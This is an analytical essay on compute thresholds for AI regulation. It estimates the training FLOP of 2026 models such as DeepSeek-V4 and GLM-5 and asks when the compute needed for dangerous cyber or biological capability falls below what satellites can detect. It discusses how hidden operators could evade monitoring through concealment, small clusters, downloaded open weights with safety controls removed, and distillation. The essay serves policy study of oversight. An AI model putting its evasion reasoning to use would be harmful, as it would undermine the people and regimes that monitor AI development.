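In 2026 DeepSeek introduced a new architecture in two sizes, V4-Flash and V4-Pro. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, gives parameter and token counts for training, but not the number of chips or chip-hours. The table applies the formula to these models and to GLM-5, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose specifications appear in Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*.

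| Model | Year | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated pre-training FLOP | H100-equivalents for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | 37 billion | 15.7 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 830 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 2,300 |
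| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3,200 |

A site could pre-train any of these models in 100 days on 1 to 3 MW. The formula can be off by a factor of two, but even double the largest estimate is only about 6,500 chips, or 6.5 MW. V4-Flash needed about 30% less pre-training compute than V3.2, yet its base version, before post-training, beat V3.2's on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests.

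### Compute and cyber capability

To judge whether this matters for safety, a monitor needs to know the capability compute for a dangerous skill. Hacking is the best-measured example. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber skills of leading models since 2023. It has always found that the most capable ones are closed, which means their developers keep the parameters private instead of letting anyone download them, as developers of open-weight models do. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

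V4-Pro was available by April 2026 and GLM-5.2 by June. Given the lag, they matched closed models from somewhere between September 2025 and February 2026. V4-Pro's pre-training took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. GLM-5.2's compute is unknown, but if Z.ai started from GLM-5's pre-trained parameters, it used about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP plus whatever post-training added. So by the first half of 2026, about 10²⁵ FLOP was enough to match the cyber skills that the best closed models had shown roughly half a year before. A site of 3,300 H100-equivalents, drawing 3.3 MW, could supply that much compute in 100 days.

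Other evaluators measured different gaps. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. According to Signal and Syntax's *AI Research Verified*, CAISI also tested V4-Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier across several fields. DeepSeek claims a lag of 3 to 6 months on reasoning tests. The company had an interest in reporting a small lag, and the evaluators used different tests, so the evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than 3 to 8 months.

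*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. These tasks are narrower than a full attack, which may explain why GLM-5.2 looked better there than in AISI's comparison.

All of this evidence concerns followers. There appears to be no public estimate of training compute for the closed models of 2026 that crossed their developers' own danger thresholds, the levels of capability at which a company's safety policy calls for extra safeguards. Outsiders therefore can't say how much compute it took to reach such a level first. If the lag stays at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight developer that publishes its parameter count may soon make it possible to estimate how much compute a follower needs. That figure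 is more relevant to a hidden site, whose operators would probably use published methods.

### Biological capability

AISI's comparison covers only cyber tasks, and the compute needed for dangerous biological skills could be quite different. A model can make progress at hacking by trying something, seeing an error and trying again, but helping somebody make a pathogen may depend more on knowing obscure facts and laboratory techniques.

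DeepSeek's two V4 models suggest that factual knowledge is harder to get with little compute than reasoning ability is. They trained on almost the same number of tokens, but V4-Pro has far more parameters and took about four times the compute. On a benchmark of short factual questions, the base versions of V4-Pro and V4-Flash answered 55% and 30% correctly. On reasoning tasks, V4-Flash came close to V4-Pro when it had more time to think. If biological misuse mostly requires knowledge, its capability compute might be higher than the cyber figure, though a model that can search the internet could look up much of what it lacks.

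Specialised models can need far less compute than general ones, because a model trained on genetic or protein sequences doesn't need to know about anything else. The 2023 US executive order therefore required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences above 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of its threshold for general models. In 100 days, 33 H100s could reach that total. The threshold was a judgement, not a measurement of danger, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. But if the threshold was roughly right, satellites could not find the relevant training runs.

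### Why capability compute is not one number

The estimates above count mainly pre-training, but developers increasingly improve models in other ways.

Post-training is the simplest example. V3's took 5,000 chip-hours, or 0.2% of the total. A year later, V3.2's took more than 10% as much compute as pre-training, according to the *DeepSeek V4* summary. If pre-training took as much compute as V3's, that is more than 260,000 chip-hours, about 50 times V3's figure. Much of it went into reinforcement learning. Patel and colleagues argue that in early 2025 reinforcement learning gave quicker gains for less compute than larger pre-training runs did. R1, which started from V3, matched OpenAI's o1 on a range of tests about four months after OpenAI announced o1.

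DeepSeek did not at first publish how much compute it used for R1. Patel and colleagues think it left this out because it would have shown that DeepSeek had more chips than its public image suggested. An outsider who knew only that V3 was trained on 2,048 chips would have underestimated the compute used for R1.

The training compute for V4 is even harder to count. DeepSeek trained separate specialist versions for mathematics, coding, instruction following and work as an agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own), then trained a single model to imitate them all. A regulator would have to decide whether to include the compute for the specialists, which DeepSeek did not release as the final product.

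A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. In DeepSeek's R1 project, about 800,000 examples were enough to teach smaller models to reason at length. If each example had 10,000 tokens and the small model had 70 billion parameters, one pass through the data would take about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP by the formula. Sixteen H100s could do that in a week. This figure excludes the compute used to train the stronger model.

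Distillation may also explain part of the progress of Chinese models. Axios reports that Graphistry's researchers suggested GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. Patel and colleagues similarly suggested in 2025 that some of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models. If these suspicions are correct, 7 × 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP understates what a developer without access to American models would need. An agreement that stopped companies from serving their strongest models would then also make secret training harder, though developers could still use outputs that had already been collected.

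Acquiring a capability that open-weight models already have takes close to zero extra training compute. Users can download the parameters, remove the safety controls and train the model further for a particular purpose. Monitoring training runs can no longer keep the cyber skills of V4-Pro or GLM-5.2 from anyone. It could still prevent someone from going well beyond them, but the hidden run would start from the downloaded model and need only the additional compute.

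Finally, a model can do better if it thinks for longer when someone uses it. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash, at its highest thinking effort, reasons about as well as GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. Producing a token takes about a third as many operations as training on one, so 100,000 tokens of thinking by V4-Flash would take about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, not counting the extra operations that long texts require. An H100 at 35% utilisation could do this in about eight seconds. The model would have to think this long about a billion times to use as much compute as its pre-training took.

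Extra thinking replaces only part of the training, though. V4-Flash still trailed V4-Pro on the hardest agent tasks and on factual knowledge, so how much a user can gain from the extra compute depends on the task. No training threshold counts this compute.

### Where lawmakers and treaty drafters draw the line

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and requires its developer to assess and reduce the risks. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, as the 2023 executive order did, and require developers of these frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

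Four of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared name a compute threshold. One is MIRI's agreement, which uses the same 10²⁴ limit as the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It*. Another, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, proposes a global "pause button" for AI development. The other two, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, would license large training runs and ban still larger ones.

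The table compares each row with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount of computation that 10,000 H100-equivalents can do in 100 days. A site with that many chips is the smallest that satellites reliably find.

| FLOP | Who set or proposed it | Effect | Reason given | H100-equivalents for 100 days | Compared with 3 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | MIRI; If Anyone Builds It | Ban | Nobody knows when further progress would produce superintelligence | 330 | Below |
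| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Duties to assess and reduce risk | Models this large probably have high-impact capabilities | 3,300 | Below |
| 10²⁵ | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ban | To make a worldwide pause possible | 3,300 | Below |
| 10²⁵ | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | Licence | To oversee large runs before they reach the banned size | 3,300 | Below |
| 10²⁶ | California and New York | Safety plans and incident reports | To single out the most advanced models | 33,000 | Above |
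| 10²⁷ | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | Ban | To keep developers from building superintelligence | 330,000 | Above |

The reasons for these limits explain why a limit exists better than why it was set at a particular number. The 10²⁴ limit, for instance, is a best guess. The EU's limit roughly matched the largest models when lawmakers chose it, since Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10²⁵ FLOP. The American states' limit was at first higher than almost any model had reached. According to Epoch AI, the first model in its data to pass 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

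A 100-day training run needs about 33 MW at 10²⁶ FLOP and about 330 MW at 10²⁷ FLOP, so satellites would probably find either site if the operator did nothing to hide it. At 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the size of V4-Pro's pre-training, the site needs only 3.3 MW. Satellites could therefore help enforce only limits that are too high to stop a model like V4-Pro. A limit low enough to stop it would have to rely on chip records, informants or inspections. Even the higher limits would be harder to enforce against an operator willing to train for longer, because 10,000 chips would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about 11 months.

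*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* also propose limits on computing speed, which a monitor can compare with the size of a building. *A Narrow Path* would ban clusters faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s, almost exactly the size that satellites can reliably find. *Keep the Future Human* would set the ban ten times higher, at about 100,000 H100s. They would require licences for clusters above about 100 and 1,000 H100s respectively. DeepSeek's cluster ran at about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so it would have needed a licence under both proposals, even though V3's total of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP was below their licensing threshold for training runs.

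Some newer rules address training after the first run. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP and counts any further training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training. An operator who started from such a model, for example by downloading open weights, would therefore have a tenth of the usual limit. V3.2's post-training used at least 10% of V3's total FLOP, which would have exceeded that lower limit. *A Narrow Path* requires a licence for changes that increase a model's capabilities, regardless of FLOP. Capabilities are closer to what regulators care about, but somebody has to test the model to know whether the rule applies.

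### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Critics of these thresholds can point out that GLM-5 and V4-Pro are far more capable than GPT-4 and GLM-4, yet their pre-training falls just below the EU's line while the older models are above it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, from 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that Z.ai's GLM-4, from early 2024, took 1.2 × 10²⁵. GLM-5 took a little over half of GLM-4's total by the formula above, and V4-Pro took less than half of GPT-4's.

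V4-Pro is so close to the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP that whether it crosses depends on how its compute is counted. The estimate of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP covers only pre-training, but the Act also counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. Post-training added at least 10% for V3.2, and adding 10% for V4-Pro would bring its total to 1.07 × 10²⁵. The Commission also accepts errors of up to 30% in developers' estimates, which is enough to put V4-Pro on either side of the threshold.

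Outside estimates near a threshold can also depend on judgement. The developer of Inflection-2.5 said the model was trained with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI still listed it at 10²⁵ FLOP, because it outperformed its predecessor, Inflection-2, which the developer had reported training with 10²⁵ FLOP. This is a sensible guess, but it infers compute from capability, which is the reverse of what the law does.

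A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* had identified over 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025, and developers announced about two a month during 2024. Epoch AI projects around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. A regulator using a fixed threshold would have to supervise a growing number of ordinary models while missing some efficient ones that are more dangerous.

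Defenders of thresholds can accept these objections. Wasil and colleagues concede that no single metric is perfect but recommend FLOP because it is relatively straightforward. A developer can calculate it before a run begins, whereas testers need an existing model. Regulators can therefore use compute to choose which runs to examine, then use tests to judge how dangerous the resulting models are. This works better with companies that cooperate than with hidden developers. A hidden developer will not hand over a model for testing, so there is no second check if the threshold is wrong.

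How FLOP are counted also matters. The If Anyone Builds It draft counts the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Without that rule, a developer who trained in 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek partly did, could claim to have done half as much computation.

Its drafters also expected their numbers to become outdated. The head of the proposed monitoring agency could change the FLOP limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the agency's 15-member council approved it. Lowering a limit also means that monitors have to find smaller sites. If the limit fell from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, a 100-day run at the limit would need 33 chips instead of 330, and 33 chips draw about as much power as a dozen electric kettles.

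## When the compute needed falls below the detection floor

Regulators may have to keep lowering any limit set in FLOP, because each year developers find ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. Meanwhile, the detection floor rises, because a 10 MW site can do more computation as chips improve. Eventually the compute needed for a given capability drops below the floor, letting a developer reach it at a site that satellites would probably miss.

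### The crossing time

Let C₀ be the training compute of the first model to reach some capability, and F₀ the smallest training run that satellites reliably find. Algorithmic progress divides the compute needed by a factor g each year, so after t years a developer needs C₀ ÷ gᵗ. Better chips multiply the floor by a factor h each year, which takes it to F₀ × hᵗ. The two amounts are equal when

t = ln(C₀ ÷ F₀) ÷ ln(g × h)

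where ln is the natural logarithm.

The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 17 times the floor of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is what 10,000 H100-equivalents can do in 100 days. With g = 3 and h = 1.4, the compute needed falls below the floor after 2.81 ÷ 1.44, or about 2.0 years, in mid-2027. If active concealment raises the floor tenfold to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, this happens after about four months, in November 2025.

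Both starting figures are uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 relies largely on public statements from xAI, which Epoch AI describes as often vague. The estimate assumes 246 million H100-hours, which give 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP only if the chips ran at 57% of their peak speed. At the 35% used for the floor, they give 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the compute needed falls below the floor after 1.6 years instead of 2.0. If the operator trains for a year instead of 100 days, the floor rises to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the compute needed falls below it after about 1.1 years, starting from the 5 × 10²⁶ estimate.

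### How fast the floor rises

The value h = 1.4 comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which compares the best AI chips of successive years at 16-bit precision. At that rate, efficiency doubles every two years. Epoch AI's more recent overview, *AI energy use*, still gives roughly 40% a year.

Google's Omaha site shows the effect in a single place, because each of its buildings has the same 79 MW of power for computing. The dates and capacities in the table come from Epoch AI's entry for the site, and the last two rows are projections.

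| Building | In operation from | H100-equivalents added | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | 1,400 |
| 4 | January 2028 | 304,000 | 3,800 |
| 5 | July 2028 | 401,000 | 5,100 |

The projections imply that the whole site's computing speed per megawatt will rise 1.6-fold a year until July 2028. Individual buildings improve slightly faster, at about 1.7-fold a year. Both rates exceed 1.4-fold, perhaps partly because Epoch AI counts 8-bit speeds here. Sites also reach a given efficiency at different times. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* lists 88,000 H100-equivalents on 82 MW, while Omaha's first two buildings need 158 MW for the same computing speed.

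The crossing time depends little on h. At g = 3, raising h from 1.4 to 1.7 shortens it from 2.0 years to 1.7, and setting h to 1, which means no improvement, lengthens it to 2.6. An h of 1 may be right for a hidden site under an agreement that tracks new chips, since the operator would have only old ones.

### How fast the compute needed falls

Estimates of g differ far more. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two tests of how well a model predicts text. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year, usually rounded to 3. The 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to factors of 5.3 to 1.8. The estimate covers only pre-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar figures, a guess of 4 by Anthropic's chief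 executive Dario Amodei and an estimate of 3 from the falling price of running open models.

Most benchmarks last only months or a few years before the best models get nearly everything right, so long trends are hard to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then related a model's score to its training compute:

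capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from using more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models of one generation share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of about 6 a year (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168)).

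Most of the uncertainty is in k. When k is small, extra compute adds little capability, so a given improvement in b is equivalent to a large increase in compute. Llama 2 gives k = 0.20 and a yearly factor of 4, while Llama 3.1 gives k = 0.12 and a factor of 20. Ho and colleagues' full range for the yearly factor is 1 to 50.

The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher, lead author of MIRI's draft agreement. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) combined Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several scores, he tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach it and fitted a line to the decline. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement of the data was 57-fold.

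Individual lines showed the compute needed falling by anywhere from twofold to 30,000-fold. The 30,000-fold line starts with Grok 3, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less compute. Scher acknowledges that nobody made algorithms ten times better in that week. After weighing other studies, he estimates that the compute needed falls 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

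Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these studies and estimates about 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, when all training compute is included. This estimate is the personal best guess of one Epoch AI researcher, who also worked on both studies by Ho and colleagues.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from what each study measured. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study left out post-training, which has since produced much of the progress. Scher measured catch-up, meaning how soon anyone can match an existing model with less compute. Ho and colleagues' 2025 study examined how much improvements in algorithms helped the leading developers.

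Followers can catch up faster because they know a result is possible, may know the method, and can train on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. In an early example, according to Epoch AI, a small copy of the language model BERT kept 97% of its capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. The 2025 study excluded distilled models, but Scher included them. Scher's choice seems right for a hidden site as long as the operator can query or download a strong model.

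Better data may explain much of the rest. A tenfold gain in efficiency each year would amount to a million-fold gain over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two designs do not look that different. Epoch AI suspects that much of the gain came from filtered and synthetic training text aimed at the tasks developers care about.

An algorithm's advantage can also grow with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, in experiments described in Epoch AI's review. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times, but that is at least five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Developers were scaling up their runs throughout this period,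 so some of the apparent progress from new ideas may come from one old idea that saves more compute at larger scales.

The table applies the formula to each estimate, starting from Grok 4's release.

| g | Basis | Crossing, no concealment | Crossing, with concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.0 years (mid-2027) | 4 months |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 1.3 years (November 2026) | 3 months |
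| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.1 years (August 2026) | 2 months |
| 16 | Scher, median | 0.9 years (June 2026) | 2 months |
| 60 | Scher, weighted average | 0.6 years (February 2026) | 6 weeks |

g varies 20-fold between the first and last rows, but the crossing time varies only about threefold. The crossing falls in 2025 in every row with concealment.

### A check against real models

Benchmark scores suggest that the compute needed fell below the satellite floor even sooner. In Scher's data, Grok 4 was the first model to score at least 65 on the index. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an experimental model released 12 weeks after Grok 4, on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 1/130 of Grok 4's compute and one-eighth of the satellite floor.

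The 130-fold drop in compute over 12 weeks overstates how fast algorithms improved. DeepSeek had pre-trained the underlying model in 2024, before Grok 4 existed, and the compute estimates in Scher's data mostly leave out post-training, on which xAI spent heavily. Grok 4 also probably used far more compute than its score required. GPT-5, released a month later, got a similar score with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Starting from GPT-5, the crossing time is about seven months at g = 3 and under four at g = 10. With concealment there is no wait, because 22,000 H100-equivalents could do the whole run in 100 days.

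The formula therefore gives a date that is too late when C₀ comes from a developer who used far more compute than necessary. A better value for C₀ would be the smallest amount of compute that could have reached the capability at the time, but outsiders learn that amount only after someone has reached the capability with it.

Scher also made a forecast that could test his rate. He expected the lowest training compute for a model with a score of 65 to be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP by 29 September 2026, with an 80% interval of 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2025 study, forecast 3 × 10²³. DeepSeek's V4-Flash used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in pre-training, more than either forecast, but it is a better model than V3.2, so it doesn't show how little compute a score of 65 now requires.

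### Do benchmark gains carry over to dangerous skills?

All the estimates of g are based on benchmark performance. Developers can tune models to popular tests, and questions can leak into training data, so scores may rise faster than real ability. Shah raised both objections in the comments on Scher's post but still accepted that 3 is too low for catch-up. Epoch AI's reviewer thinks tuning justifies only slightly more scepticism about fast progress, because models transfer some of what they learn to other tasks.

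A model's score on the 2025 scale also correlates strongly (R² = 0.85) with a more practical measure of ability, the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. But a single score doesn't capture specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A developer who concentrated on one dangerous skill might therefore reduce the compute needed for it faster than the general trend suggests.

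AISI found that open-weight models trail closed ones by only months in hacking, which shows that followers catch up quickly. Biological skills may be harder to compress, and if g for them is only 2, the compute needed takes 2.7 years to fall from Grok 4's level to below the detection floor.

Newer models also score higher partly because they think for longer. Scher argues that this costs too little to matter much for catastrophic misuse, citing a study in which language models developed working software exploits for about $24 each. Shah agrees that such sums would not deter anyone if the tasks models can do today were catastrophic, but thinks current models are far from that point and that cost matters for the most demanding tasks they can do.

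### Would progress slow if large experiments were banned?

An agreement that capped training runs would also limit the experiments that produce better algorithms. Developers spend heavily on these experiments. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* reports that OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though its final training run got smaller. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas saying that such experiments are essential before a long and expensive run.

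In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) divides algorithmic advances into those that help at any size and those that help only in large models. His team tested several on a small, 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, where three that help at any size together cut compute by a factor of 3.5. Advances that need large models, chiefly the transformer and its derivatives, can save a factor of 10 to 50 or more, and he attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to them. He concludes that a limit on hardware would slow progress but not stop it. The MIT researchers who did the transformer comparison report a similar split in a forum linkpost, with most of the innovations they tested saving less than a factor of 10 combined.

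Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI takeoff, disputes the importance of large experiments. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller ones, and that progress has not slowed although few groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that "small" at a leading company now means dozens or hundreds of H100s. Even if that is right, clusters of that size are far below the satellite detection floor, so the experiments that find the next big saving could go unseen. And if better data causes much of the progress, a cap on experiments would have little effect on that part.

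At the rates Rahman assumed under an agreement, g = 1.5 and h = 1.06, the compute needed falls from Grok 4's level to below the detection floor in six years without concealment and about 13 months with it. These rates are untested because nobody has observed AI research under such restrictions.

Progress could also speed up if AI systems took over AI research. Epoch AI's reviewer gives about a 15% chance that automated research would produce a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in a year. In that case, the compute needed would fall below the detection floor in less than three months. He thinks it more likely that a shortage of computing power would hold such research back.

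### Does it matter if the leaders are far ahead?

A hidden site training at the detection floor falls further behind the leaders each year if they are free to increase their compute. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, while the floor rises only 1.4-fold a year. On Ho and colleagues' 2025 scale, leading models gained about 0.55 points a year. A model trained at the floor would gain about 0.35 points a year, 0.30 from better algorithms and the rest from more efficient chips. The initial gap of about 0.47 points, a little less than the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, would therefore widen by about 0.2 points a year.

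Whether that is reassuring depends on the danger. If the worry is that a state will gain a military advantage over its rivals, the gap between their models matters, and a model two years behind may be of limited use. This is close to the "militarily significant" standard in arms control. If the worry is that a model will help someone make a pathogen, the model's absolute capability matters, and a better model elsewhere does not make it less useful to the attacker. Defenders may benefit from the better model, but only if they have time to use it.

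An agreement that stops the leaders also stops their lead over a site at the detection floor from growing. If the leaders halted at Grok 4's level while progress elsewhere continued at g = 6, that site would catch up in 1.3 years and then move ahead. Research would probably slow during a halt, so catching up would take longer, but detecting small runs still matters more for a pause than for ordinary regulation.

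### Lower the floor by tracking chips

Monitors can lower the detection floor, mainly by tracking chips instead of buildings. By the formula, each tenfold reduction in the floor delays the crossing by ln(10) ÷ ln(g × h). With h = 1.4, that is 1.6 years at g = 3, 0.9 years at g = 10 and six months at g = 60. To keep pace with g = 3, satellites would need to find sites of 2.4 MW after one year and 0.6 MW after two, which no published method can do.

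Lower compute thresholds weaken chip tracking less because each chip has its own record. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking of new chips and inspection of known sites to keep working as thresholds fall, though at a higher cost because more people could break the rules. Secret chip factories might become feasible if a violation needed only simpler chips, but they would still be easier to find than the data centres they supplied.

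A chip register is hard to rely on because existing chips are already dispersed and it would cover only clusters above a minimum size. The draft agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents allows about 5 × 10²² FLOP in 100 days. If matching V4-Pro took 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2026, 16 chips could train an equally capable model in 100 days once 4.9 years had passed at g = 3, or 2.3 years at g = 10. It would probably take longer, because savings that depend on scale shrink in small runs. However, Koopmanschap and Barten warn that further progress could move training onto consumer graphics cards, which their analysis leaves out and which no proposed register could easily cover.

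### Restrict the research

Reducing g slows the decline in the compute needed, which delays every later crossing of the detection floor, while lowering the floor only adds a fixed delay. *Article VIII* of the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would restrict research that makes frontier models more capable or more efficient to build. It would also restrict research on distributed training, training methods for consumer hardware, better AI chips and alternatives to machine learning. A division of the monitoring agency would sort the restricted work into controlled research, which it would supervise, and banned research, which countries could not fund, teach or publish.

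The drafters cite nuclear secrecy as a precedent. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons was secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. The US government has also issued hundreds of secrecy orders on cryptography patents. These precedents are not fully settled, however. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy violates freedom of speech. Congress had already loosened the rules in 1954 to allow a civilian nuclear industry, and AI has far more civilian uses.

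Enforcement is the harder problem, because a monitor who cannot find a 1 MW training run has little chance of finding a researcher testing an idea on eight chips. The ban would work mainly by closing off publication, conferences and salaries, which would slow an open field considerably but affect a secret state programme less. It is also unclear whether the draft covers better training data, which may account for much of the progress. Methods already public, including DeepSeek's, would stay available. Koopmanschap and Barten list the effect of research bans as an open question, so the six-year figure above is a guess.

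Research that makes models cheaper to train can be hard to separate from research that makes them easier to understand or control, so broad restrictions would also slow safety work.

### Accept the floor and prepare

Governments could instead use detection to gain warning time. Leading developers usually reach a dangerous capability first, and testers can measure it then. The crossing time is roughly how long defenders have before someone could train an equivalent model unseen. Against hacking, defenders could use the leading model during that time to find and fix flaws in widely used software. Against biological threats, they could improve DNA order screening, outbreak surveillance and stocks of medical supplies. These measures also help against people who download an open-weight model, whom detection would miss because they never need a training run.

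The warning may be too short. At g = 10, it is about a year starting from Grok 4's level, but only two months if the operator conceals the site, and less if the leading model was already efficient. Hospitals and small utilities can take longer than that to update their software, and vaccines take longer still to test and produce. Preparation also does not stop a government that wants a hidden model for its own military, and some dangers, such as a system its developers cannot control, may have no adequate defence.

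A detection floor was easier to accept for nuclear testing than it is for AI. What a country can learn from an explosion of a few tonnes changes slowly, so negotiators could judge once whether such tests mattered. The capabilities available below the AI floor grow every year, so a government that accepted the floor would have to repeat that judgement with each new generation of models.
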